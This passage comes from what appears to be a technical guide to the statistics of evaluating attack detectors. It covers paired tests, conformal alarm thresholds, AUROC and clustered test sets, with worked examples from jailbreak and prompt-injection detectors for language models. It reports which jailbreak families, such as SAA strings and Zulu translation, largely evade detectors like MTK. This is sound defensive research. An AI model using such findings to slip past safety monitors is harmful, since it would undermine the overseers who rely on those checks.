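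Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the sample size for such a test. If d is the share of attacks on which the detectors disagree and δ is the difference between their detection rates, his formula amounts to:

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

For detectors with rates of 98% and 99%, it gives:

| Overlap between misses | Share of attacks with a disagreement | Attacks needed |
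|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 2.96% | about 2,300 |
| B also misses half of what A misses | 2.0% | about 1,560 |
| B also misses everything that A misses | 1.0% | about 780 |

Even in the first row, the total number of attacks halves because both detectors use the same 2,300. In the last row, the conclusion would depend on only about eight disagreements, all in A's favour.

Across 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions, Kotawala found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the formula for separate samples. In theory, the factor is 1/(1 − ρ) for models with similar accuracy, where ρ is the correlation between their results. For detectors near 100%, a difference in miss rates limits the correlation and therefore the saving. With detection rates of 98% and 99%, the correlation can't exceed 0.70, so the saving is at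 most a factor of three.

With few disagreements, the version of the test also matters. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares methods of detecting AI-written text, uses the exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise. Comparisons of detectors close to 100% will mostly have fewer than 25. The exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.063. For small tests, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and so gives 0.031 for 5–0. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the exact test found real differences about three percentage points less often than the mid-p test, and both kept false positives close to 5%.

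If one detector has a perfect score, a paired comparison with another doesn't require the individual results. On the 26 FGSM pictures, one of the single-simplification detectors caught all 26 and the next best caught 19. The two therefore disagreed on seven pictures, all caught only by the first, which gives an exact p-value of 0.016. Correcting for all six comparisons among the four detectors would raise it to 0.09.

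Researchers disagree about the best interval for the size of a paired difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of results. Arawjo found that Bonett and Price's simpler adjustment of the textbook interval had better worst-case coverage and control of false positives. Either is preferable to the bootstrap, which in Arawjo's simulations fell short of 95% coverage on paired yes-or-no data even with 100 items.

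### When to withhold an estimate

Some researchers report no estimate below a minimum sample size. Arawjo's software produces no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff he describes as only loosely based on his simulations.

When a detector's accuracy is close to 100%, requiring a minimum number of errors can be more useful than requiring a minimum number of test items. Biswas measured how confident prompt-injection detectors were when they missed an attack. He defined severity as the average, over all missed attacks, of 1 minus the detector's attack probability, so a severity near 1 means that the detector gave the missed attacks probabilities near 0. If a detector missed fewer than ten attacks in a test, he reported neither the severity nor its interval.

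The rule applied to the best result, in which the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 4 of 396 jailbreaks, a detection rate of 99.0%. Biswas omitted the severity, which would have been an average of only four scores, but still reported the miss rate, which is based on all 396 attacks, with a bootstrap interval of 0.3% to 2.0%. (The Wilson interval is 0.4% to 2.6%.) On another test, with hidden instructions that contained scams or misinformation, the same detector missed 13 of 60 attacks, enough for Biswas to report its severity of 0.998.

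The threshold of ten is a convention, and a paper could also list the four scores. Under this rule, analyzing the misses of a detector that catches 99% of attacks takes about 1,000 attacks, because only then can ten misses be expected. Biswas writes that severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every type of attack, but because of the rule, there is no published severity to support this for the best detector on jailbreaks.

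## How the alarm threshold moves both rates

Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals describe a detector whose threshold is already fixed. The threshold usually comes from a sample of clean inputs, and another sample would have led to a different threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, on both attacks and clean inputs. A threshold that is too low therefore raises the adversarial detection rate and lowers the clean detection rate, and one that is too high does the reverse.

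### A threshold with a guaranteed average

Yun and colleagues use a rule that needs no attacks. The operator chooses a target false alarm rate α, such as 5%, and scores n clean inputs that played no part in building the detector. These inputs are the calibration set. The threshold is the k-th smallest of their scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. From then on, the detector flags every input that scores above the threshold. With 100 calibration inputs and a 5% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score.

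This keeps the average false alarm rate at or below α if the clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration inputs and the next clean input are equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one pool satisfy this. The proof only counts ranks:

1. Add the next clean input's score to the n calibration scores. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.
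2. The detector flags it only if it lies above the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that it has one of the top n + 1 − k ranks.
3. The probability of a false alarm is therefore (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).
4. Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at most α.

Ties can only lower the probability, because a score equal to the threshold doesn't set off the alarm. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector computes its scores, so it also holds for a useless detector.

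The "+ 1" matters in small samples. If an operator set the threshold at the 95th smallest of 100 scores, exactly 5% of the calibration inputs would lie above it, but the average false alarm rate on new inputs would be 6/101, or 5.9%.

The average false alarm rate can only be a multiple of 1/(n + 1). With 100 clean calibration inputs, it can be 4.95% or 5.94% but nothing in between. The threshold rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank scores to obtain guarantees. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap between the target and the average, which is zero only when (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number. With a 5% target and fewer than 19 clean inputs, k is larger than n, and the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite, so the detector never raises an alarm. A 1% target needs at least 99 clean inputs,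 and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

Schöttle and colleagues set their threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean pictures, which is the case k = n. Their average false alarm rate is at most one in 50,001 if later pictures come from the same source and nobody fitted the score to those 50,000.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. But the operator has only one set and one threshold, and the true false alarm rate may be well above the target for as long as that threshold is in use. Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that a guarantee that holds on average for many researchers may not satisfy any one of them.

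The size of this variation follows from a short argument, which Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, give for a detector that checks whether a picture came from a certified image generator. Replace each clean score by the share of all possible clean inputs that score below it. The results are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a beta distribution, so the true false alarm rate follows Beta(n + 1 − k, k). These ranges contain the true rate for 95% of calibration sets:

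| Calibration inputs | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6–9.9% | 0.03–3.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.7–6.4% | 0.5–1.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6–5.4% | 0.8–1.2% |

Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). Since nα is about the number of calibration inputs above the threshold, a clean detection rate near 100% depends on a handful of inputs in both the calibration set and the test set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, about 50 fall above a 5% threshold and about 10 above a 1% threshold.

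*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration inputs for most purposes. In its example, the target is 10% and the true rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. For a detector with a 1% target, 1,000 inputs are too few. Even with 1,600, the true rate exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of calibration sets. Yao and Juarez calibrated on 10,000 images, and their 95% ranges were still 0.371–0.647% for a target of 0.5% and 0.048–0.171% for a target of 0.1%.

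An operator who wants assurance about one particular threshold can set it higher. With 1,000 calibration inputs, using the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st gives 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate is at most 5%. The average false alarm rate then drops to 3.9%, and the detector catches fewer attacks. This level of confidence requires at least 59 calibration inputs for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. By the same calculation, supporting a detection rate of at least 95% requires 59 attacks without a miss, and supporting 99% requires 299.

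The beta distribution assumes that scores don't tie. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) extends it to data with many scores of exactly zero, as long as the threshold falls among the nonzero scores. Ties at the top are a bigger problem. If more than 5% of clean inputs score the maximum of 1.00, a 5% threshold will usually also be 1.00, and the detector will then never raise an alarm.

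### What Yun and colleagues measured

Yun and colleagues checked the rule on CIFAR-10. They built the detector with 45,000 clean training pictures, then split the 10,000 official test pictures at random into 5,000 for calibration and 5,000 for measuring false alarms. To imitate smaller calibration sets, they drew 100 random subsets of each size. The target was 5%, and the second and fourth columns of this table follow from the rule and the beta distribution:

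| Calibration pictures | Average the rule implies | Measured rate, mean ± standard deviation | Standard deviation implied by the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95% | 5.25% ± 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 250 | 4.78% | 5.04% ± 1.17 | 1.34 |
| 500 | 4.99% | 5.50% ± 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 5.00% | 5.31% ± 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2,500 | 5.00% | 5.51% ± 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 5.00% | 5.58% | 0.31 |

One in 20 subsets of 100 pictures led to a false alarm rate above 8.32%. The spread measured for subsets of 2,500 pictures understates the real spread, because these subsets each contain half of the same 5,000 pictures, so they overlap heavily.

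Every mean is above 5%, which is consistent with the guarantee. All the rows use the same evaluation pictures and draw on the same calibration pictures, so a single random split affects them all. The final 5.58% is 279 false alarms among 5,000 pictures, with a Wilson interval of 4.98% to 6.25%. That interval only just includes 5%, but it treats the threshold as fixed and so leaves out chance variation in the calibration half. The calibration and evaluation halves each contribute a standard deviation of about 0.31 points, or 0.44 points combined, so 5.58% is only 1.3 standard deviations above the target.

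### When clean inputs change

Exchangeability fails when the inputs in use differ from the calibration inputs. Yun and colleagues altered clean pictures in ways that have nothing to do with an attack and measured false alarms twice, first with the original 5% threshold and then with a threshold calibrated on pictures altered in the same way:

| Change to the clean pictures | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, recalibrated threshold |
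|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The clean detection rate fell from about 95% to 21% when the pictures were pixelated, although no attacker had altered them. A larger calibration set of ordinary pictures would not have helped. Recalibrating on pixelated pictures restores the false alarm rate by raising the threshold until about 95% of them score below it, but the detector then misses any attack that also scores below the new threshold.

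Noise can multiply the false alarm rate more at a strict threshold than at a loose one. In a separate test, Yun and colleagues added strong random noise that didn't change the classifier's answers. The false alarm rate rose from 5% to 17.51% at one threshold, about three and a half times, and from 1% to 12.38% at a stricter one, about twelve times. The stricter threshold still gave fewer false alarms.

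Calibrating the alarm threshold on several kinds of clean input is safer than calibrating it on one. For a related score, a threshold set only on cropped pictures caught 96.12% of attacks but flagged 26.61% of clean mirrored pictures and 22.31% of clean noisy ones. A threshold set on all three kinds caught 88.41% of attacks and flagged between 4.26% and 5.61% of the clean pictures of each kind.

### Curated prompts and real users

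Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues studied the same problem for jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*. They mainly studied MTK, a detector introduced by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, MTK compares the prompt's internal representation with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts, and records how the nearest harmless ones rank. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts, while jailbreaks tend to start near malicious ones and move away. MTK flags prompts whose sequence of ranks is unusual for a harmless prompt. Its developers reported 95% detection at a 5% false alarm rate.

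Tehabsim and colleagues tested three other detectors that use the model's internal signals. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those states. For comparison, they included windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable stretches of the prompt's text are. They ran all five on four models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks, none of which targeted the detectors, were published prompts from twelve jailbreak families, ranging from odd strings of characters to persuasive rewording and translation into Zulu.

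The team set thresholds separately on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and on about 1,000 real users' prompts from ToxicChat. They then measured false alarms on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and 500 from WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts.

With the Dolly threshold and a 5% target, MTK's false alarm rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but on ToxicChat it ranged from 11.6% with Llama-3 to 27.2% with Mistral. Because the calibration set had only 200 prompts, chance could explain some of the excess. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore compared the results with an upper limit of about 9%, which chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. Most combinations of detector and model exceeded that limit, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms than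 the Dolly threshold, which suggests that the type of prompt caused the excess. Dolly prompts had lower scores than real users' prompts, so many ordinary users' prompts exceeded a threshold that 95% of Dolly prompts fell below.

Moving to the ToxicChat threshold changed both rates. Detection here is the average over the twelve families and counts all attack prompts, whether or not they work:

| Detector and model | Dolly threshold: false alarms / detection | ToxicChat threshold: false alarms / detection |
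|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% / 96.5% | 5.4% / 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% / 93.3% | 3.2% / 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% / 95.4% | 4.0% / 70.5% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 7.8% / 77.5% | 4.4% / 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% / 3.7% | 7.2% / 9.4% |

A report on MTK with Llama-2 could truthfully state a 95% clean detection rate on Dolly and a 96.5% adversarial detection rate at the same threshold. An operator whose users write prompts like those in ToxicChat would not get both rates, because almost one in four harmless prompts would set off the alarm at that threshold. If the operator changed the threshold to make the false alarm rate tolerable, the detector would miss 43% of attacks.

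ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate any given company's traffic. Thresholds set on one transferred to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly transferred to either, but not exactly, so an operator still needs to set the threshold using clean inputs from the system that the detector will guard.

### High AUROC with low detection at the threshold

AUROC can stay high while detection at the working threshold is poor. It equals the average adversarial detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, but an operator uses only a small range of low false alarm rates. Rates below 1% get one hundredth of the weight in that average.

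Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of clean inputs and lower than the other 6%. AUROC is then 0.94. The detector catches no attacks at a false alarm rate of 5% and all of them at 7%.

MTK came close to this with Llama-2 on SAA, a jailbreak family that wraps a harmful request in a template and adds an optimised string of characters. AUROC was 0.942, but at the ToxicChat threshold, where the false alarm rate was 5.4%, the detector caught only 11.4% of these attacks. It caught all of them when the false alarm rate rose to 7.6%, which on 500 clean prompts means 11 more false alarms (38 instead of 27). If clean and adversarial scores had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant about 73% detection at the ToxicChat threshold.

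The detection rate that a given AUROC guarantees is easy to work out. The curve of detection against false alarms never falls, so at false alarm rate f:

adversarial detection rate ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

This limit has the same form as the one set by detector accuracy, with f in place of the attack share. An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees at least 80% detection at a 5% false alarm rate, but guarantees no detection rate above zero at a 1% false alarm rate. Guaranteeing 90% detection at a 1% false alarm rate requires an AUROC of 0.999.

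A small difference in AUROC can accompany a large difference in detection rate. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different harmful requests and tested them with and without the added string. On Llama-2, removing the string raised AUROC from 0.940 to 0.979 and the detection rate from 11.2% to 93.5%.

A low detection rate can also mean that the scores rank attacks badly. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, so these attacks mostly scored below harmless prompts, and no reasonable threshold would catch them. A slightly lower threshold would catch the MTK attacks on Llama-2. Reporting AUROC alongside the detection rate helps distinguish poor ranking from a threshold that is set too high.

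With a 1% false-alarm target, the highest average detection rate for any of the four internal detectors on any model was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model (0.962 against 0.938) but caught only 17.4% of attacks. The ranking also reversed on Llama-2. Windowed perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.574, barely better than guessing, while MTK's was 0.935. But at the 1% target, perplexity caught more attacks than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%) with fewer false alarms (0.6% against 1.4%). About half of perplexity's average detection rate came from the SAA attack, which it caught every time.

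These 1% results are approximate. The measured false alarm rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, so some detectors had five times as many false alarms as others at the same nominal setting.

### An interval that includes the threshold

MTK caught 57 of 500 SAA attacks on Llama-2, or 11.4%, with a Wilson interval of 8.9% to 14.5%. That interval is fair for the one threshold used, but it is a poor estimate of what MTK catches at a 5% false alarm rate, because a slightly different calibration set could have produced a threshold at which MTK caught most of these attacks.

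How much the threshold adds depends on how steeply detection rises with false alarms. Let b be that slope, the number of percentage points of detection gained per point of false alarms. Approximately:

variance of the detection rate = d × (1 − d)/m + b² × α(1 − α)/(n + 2)

Here d is the adversarial detection rate, m is the number of attacks and n is the number of calibration inputs. The first term is the square of the usual standard error. In the second term, α(1 − α)/(n + 2) is the variance of the false alarm rate across calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this variance for the beta distribution.

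Suppose a detector catches 87% of 500 attacks at a 5% target false-alarm rate, its threshold comes from 1,000 clean inputs, and the slope of detection rate against false-alarm rate is 4. If the threshold is treated as fixed, the standard error is 1.5 points and the textbook interval is ±2.9 points. Uncertainty in the threshold has its own standard error of 2.75 points. Together they give a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval of ±6.1 points, about twice as wide. Testing more attacks would reduce only the 1.5-point error.

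The threshold hardly affects the detection rate where the curve is flat. Yun and colleagues' detector caught only 0.41 percentage points more PGD attacks when the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%. The threshold mattered more against FGSM, where the detector caught 57.67% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, 86.79% at 5% and 95.42% at 10%. A threshold set on 100 pictures to give a 5% false alarm rate could actually give almost any rate from 1% to 10%.

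The approximation breaks down where the slope changes abruptly, as it does for SAA. Resampling the data handles such cases better:

1. Draw a new calibration set of the same size from the calibration scores, with replacement, and apply the threshold rule to it.
2. Draw new clean and adversarial test sets in the same way, separately, so that each keeps its size.
3. Compute the clean and adversarial detection rates at the new threshold, and store them as a pair.
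4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each rate.

The detector has to score each input only once. Keeping the pairs matters because draws with an unusually high adversarial detection rate tend to have an unusually low clean detection rate. Two separate intervals would make it look as if both rates could be at their upper ends together.

*pROC*, a software package for such curves (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), follows the same principle and rebuilds the whole curve for each resample. In the paper's example, a neurological score predicts which of 141 patients will do badly after a brain haemorrhage. At a fixed threshold, the 95% interval was 26.0–54.0% for the share of bad outcomes caught and 89.0–98.9% for the share of good outcomes cleared. When the share of good outcomes cleared was held at 90% instead, the interval for the share of bad outcomes caught was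 32.8–68.8%. This is wider than the interval at the fixed threshold, partly because the two settings are different points on the curve. Robin and colleagues warn against fixing a threshold and then reporting the interval for only one of the two rates. They also found that 2,000 resamples, the package's default, settle only the first significant digit of an interval, and that 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

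Like any bootstrap, this one gives a zero-width interval if the detector catches every attack in every resample, so the Wilson limit is still necessary. It also can't show whether the calibration inputs were the wrong kind. For MTK on Llama-2, resampling 200 Dolly prompts would give false alarm rates of roughly 2% to 8%, and more repetitions would not bring them up to the 23.6% found with real users' prompts.

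## Test examples that are related, selected or mislabelled

The resampling scheme described above draws attacks one at a time. Like the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, it assumes that attacks are independent, but many test sets contain related ones. For example, a researcher may reword each of 50 harmful requests in ten ways, or alter the same photograph with several methods. A detector that misses one version of a request will probably miss some of the others, so 500 such attacks are weaker evidence than 500 unrelated ones.

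### What related examples are worth

The design effect is the factor by which these relationships multiply the variance of a measured rate. For groups of m related examples:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the correlation between the results for two examples from the same group. It is 0 if the results for two versions of one request are no more alike than those for versions of different requests, and 1 if the detector always catches all versions of a request or misses them all. In the formula, each result contributes its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of the m − 1 other results in its group.

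The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect. Ten versions of each of 50 requests, with ρ = 0.5, have a design effect of 5.5, so the 500 examples are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Writing more versions hardly helps. A hundred versions of each request (5,000 examples) would be equivalent to about 99, and the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.5 = 100 however many versions are added.

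In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) studied the same problem when each person wrote several of the texts. With 400 texts, a rate of 90% and ρ = 0.1, the 95% interval is about ±4.3 percentage points if each person wrote ten texts, and ±9.3 points if each wrote 50. In simulations where 5 to 50 people wrote about 30 texts each, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

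The correlation varies widely between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much grouping widened the standard errors in three tests of language models. For MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, the standard error that accounted for grouping was 1.88 times the usual one, so the 2,500 results were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. The factor was 3.05 for DROP and only 1.10 for RACE-H, although both ask several questions about each passage of text. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, measured ρ = 0.258 with 20 results per prompt, which reduced 2,400 results to an effective 407. None of these tests concerned detectors, so a detector's ρ has to be estimated from its own results.

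Researchers should estimate the correlation between results for versions of the same prompt separately for clean and adversarial inputs. A perfect detector flags every version of every attack and no version of any clean prompt. In the combined data, the results for each prompt's versions all agree, which looks like a correlation of 1 but only reflects the detector's accuracy. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes this error in tests where language models judge the same answer repeatedly. Two models seemed to have unusually high correlations until the calculation separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

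### Resampling whole groups

If a detector misses 10 of 500 attacks, its detection rate is 98%, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the ten misses are spread across requests. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. The calculation starts with the difference, for each request, between the actual catches and the catches expected at the overall rate (9.8 out of 10). The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, divided by the number of attacks.

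| The ten misses | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One version of each of ten requests | 0.63 points | 0.57 points |
| All ten versions of one request | 0.63 points | 1.98 points |

In the second row, the detector has in effect caught 49 out of 50 source requests. The Wilson interval for 49 out of 50 is 89.5% to 99.6%, compared with 96.4% to 98.9% for 490 out of 500. If a paper lists its misses by source request, readers can see which case applies.

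The cluster bootstrap does the same job by resampling. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that it draws whole requests instead of individual results. Each round draws 50 requests with replacement from the 50 in the test, and includes all ten of a request's results each time that request is drawn.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) resamples in this way when testing a detector of misbehaviour by language models, keeping together all items built from one source. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the results within each group. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, the hierarchical intervals contained the true rate 94.7% of the time and the cluster intervals 91.7%. With about three texts each, the cluster intervals were accurate and the hierarchical ones slightly too wide. Both methods added an artificial person with one correct and one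 incorrect result, because otherwise the intervals are too narrow near 100%.

After a perfect score, the data contain no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the analyst has to assume a value. These are exact lower limits for 500 catches out of 500, using ten versions of each of 50 requests:

| Assumption | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|
| All 500 results are independent | 99.3% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 97.5% |
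| Versions of a request are always caught or missed together (ρ = 1) | 92.9% |

The middle row uses a beta-binomial model, which gives each request its own detection rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Putting the effective sample size of 91 into the Clopper–Pearson formula would give 96.0%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against this because the formula is exact only for a whole number of independent trials. She recommends publishing the ordinary interval next to one from a model of the grouping. Anglin puts effective sample sizes into the Wilson formula, with a further correction for small numbers of groups, and coverage stayed close to 95% in simulations. But the true rate in those simulations was 90%, so they don't show how the method performs after a perfect score.

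Misses and trials must also be counted in the same unit. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers can calculate a rate per prompt (1.2%) but not per response. Kaur also counts an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, as one trial.

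Grouping related examples also matters when comparing detectors. If detector B misses ten unrelated attacks that detector A catches, and A misses none that B catches, the difference is significant under McNemar's test. But if the ten attacks are versions of one request, they count as a single disagreement, which isn't enough to show which detector is better.

### One request, 500 prompts

The 500 SAA prompts in *Beyond AUROC* are an extreme case because they all contain the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. The Wilson interval for MTK's detection rate on Llama-2, 8.9% to 14.5%, therefore applies only to further strings added to that request. No correction can extend the interval to other requests, because results from one request can't show how much detection rates vary between requests.

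This is why Tehabsim and colleagues built their 850 SAA prompts with different requests, taking 520 from the collection AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI. With the original strings added and the same 5% false-alarm setting, MTK's detection rates barely changed:

| Model | 500 prompts, one request | 850 prompts, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% |
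| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% |

The low rates were therefore not specific to one request. However, the 850 new prompts vary only the request and share a single template, so they still count as just one example of an SAA template.

### The best of several runs

Test results also overstate a detector's performance when researchers try several versions and publish the best. Suppose ten versions all have a true detection rate of 95%. If each is tested on 100 attacks and their results are independent, the best score will be 98.0% on average. The gain is usually smaller when the versions are tested on the same attacks, because their results tend to be correlated. The ordinary confidence interval around the best score doesn't account for this selection. The pair of simplifications published in Feature Squeezing, for instance, was the best of several on the test pictures.

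A random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can be selected in the same way. MTK's seed determines which 1,600 reference prompts it stores, which attacks the test includes, and how it builds the model that recognises unusual prompts. The published code sets a seed for each language model. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these seeds with others over 50 runs per model. The published seed had the highest average AUROC on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna and the second highest on Llama-2. If the rankings on the four models are independent, four seeds picked at random would do that well less than once in a million times. *Beyond AUROC* draws no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but a new seed would probably score lower.

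Average AUROC changed little from seed to seed, but detection rates for single attack families varied widely. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the published seed, but its median detection rate over the 50 seeds was 30.3%, with a range of 0% to 100%. The range was the same when the team redrew only the reference prompts and kept the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed. Whether MTK detects SAA on Mistral therefore depends on which harmless and malicious examples the detector stores. Every run had a detection rate below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts, so trying more seeds would not have eliminated these low rates.

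The team then changed the reference prompts deliberately, replacing 200 of the 800 malicious ones with prompts built like SAA attacks. They set the threshold again after each change and averaged the results over three reference sets:

| Model | SAA detection, before → after | Average of the other eleven families, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
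| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection at 0.2% on Llama-3, so the type of prompt caused the improvement on that model. A developer could easily swap in SAA prompts after seeing a poor test score. The new 100% would be genuine for SAA prompts, but the test would no longer show how the detector handles a family its developer hadn't prepared for. On most of these models, the improvement also came with lower detection of the other families.

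Guo and colleagues' detector, Jev, answers questions about a conversation with probabilities, and they tried 15 to 40 ways of asking and combining questions on each benchmark. To keep this selection from inflating the results, they picked the best version on one half of the data, measured it on the other half and averaged over 20 random splits, always keeping related items in the same half. Measured this way, specially worded questions improved AUROC over a generic question by only 0.006, with an interval of −0.004 to 0.015. Halving the data makes each estimate less certain, which matters when there are only a few dozen attacks. If there are too few attacks to split, evaluators can at least report the median and range over all the versions they tried.

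### Averages over attack families

Once a test covers several attack families, someone has to decide how to combine them. The twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* contained between 19 and 500 prompts. The plain mean (or macro-average) gives every family the same weight, while the pooled rate (or micro-average) gives every prompt the same weight. For MTK, with thresholds set on real users' prompts, the published family results give:

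| Model | Plain mean | Pooled rate | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57.0% | 51.3% | 3.4% (Zulu) |
| Llama-3 | 74.2% | 74.9% | 0.2% (SAA) |
| Mistral | 60.8% | 61.3% | 10.8% (AutoDAN) |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | 55.0% | 2.6% (SAA) |

The pooled rate and the plain mean across families are close here, except for Llama-2, but neither shows how low the rate is for the worst family. The two averages can be far apart even when the pooled rate is near 100%. If a detector catches all 500 prompts in each of eleven families and none of the 20 prompts in a twelfth, the pooled rate is 99.6%, the plain mean is 91.7% and the worst family's rate is 0%.

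Small families make the plain mean unstable. Detecting one more prompt in the family of 19 raises the mean by 0.44 percentage points, 26 times as much as detecting one more in a family of 500. The mean also depends on how the researchers divide attacks into families. Three of the twelve families contain the same persuasive rewording, written by three different language models. Together they have 100 prompts but a quarter of the weight, and merging them would raise Llama-3's mean from 74.2% to 76.9%.

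The pooled detection rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers collected, which rarely matches how often attackers use them. An operator who knows the actual mix can weight each attack family's rate by it. If attackers are free to choose their method, the lowest family rate is more informative than any average. That rate also needs a confidence interval, because the lowest of twelve rates may be low partly by chance. Chance doesn't explain the result on Zulu prompts, where MTK caught 17 of 500 (interval 2.1% to 5.4%). The interval is much wider for the persuasive prompts written by Llama-2, where MTK caught 9 of 37 (13% to 40%).

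### When some "attacks" are harmless

So far every label has been assumed correct. Suppose that a share e of the inputs labelled as attacks is harmless. The detector flags the genuine attacks at its true detection rate d and the harmless inputs at its false alarm rate f:

observed detection rate = (1 − e) × d + e × f

With e = 5%, d = 99% and f = 1%, this gives 94.05% + 0.05% = 94.1%. The detector appears to miss 5.9% of attacks, nearly six times its true miss rate. Other values of e give:

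| Harmless inputs among the "attacks" | Observed detection rate | Share of apparent misses that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 98.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 50% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 92% |

Label errors outnumber the detector's own misses once the label error rate e exceeds the true miss rate. A 1% label error rate would hardly affect the measured miss rate of a detector that misses 20% of attacks, but it would roughly double that of a detector that misses 1%. Attacks among the inputs labelled clean inflate the measured false alarm rate in the same way. If 1% of those inputs are attacks, a false alarm rate of 1% would be measured as about 2%.

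Solving the formula for d corrects the observed rate:

d = (observed rate − e × f) / (1 − e)

The estimated true rate is very sensitive to e. An observed 94.1% gives a true rate of 98.0% if e is 4%, 99.0% if it is 5%, and slightly over 100% if it is 6%. Estimating a label error rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 checked labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested ways to reduce the number of checks on 30,908 ImageNet pictures, 8.09% of which had wrong labels. Its most efficient method still needed a median of 1,394 checks for a margin of two points, although the auditor can stop at any time without invalidating the interval.

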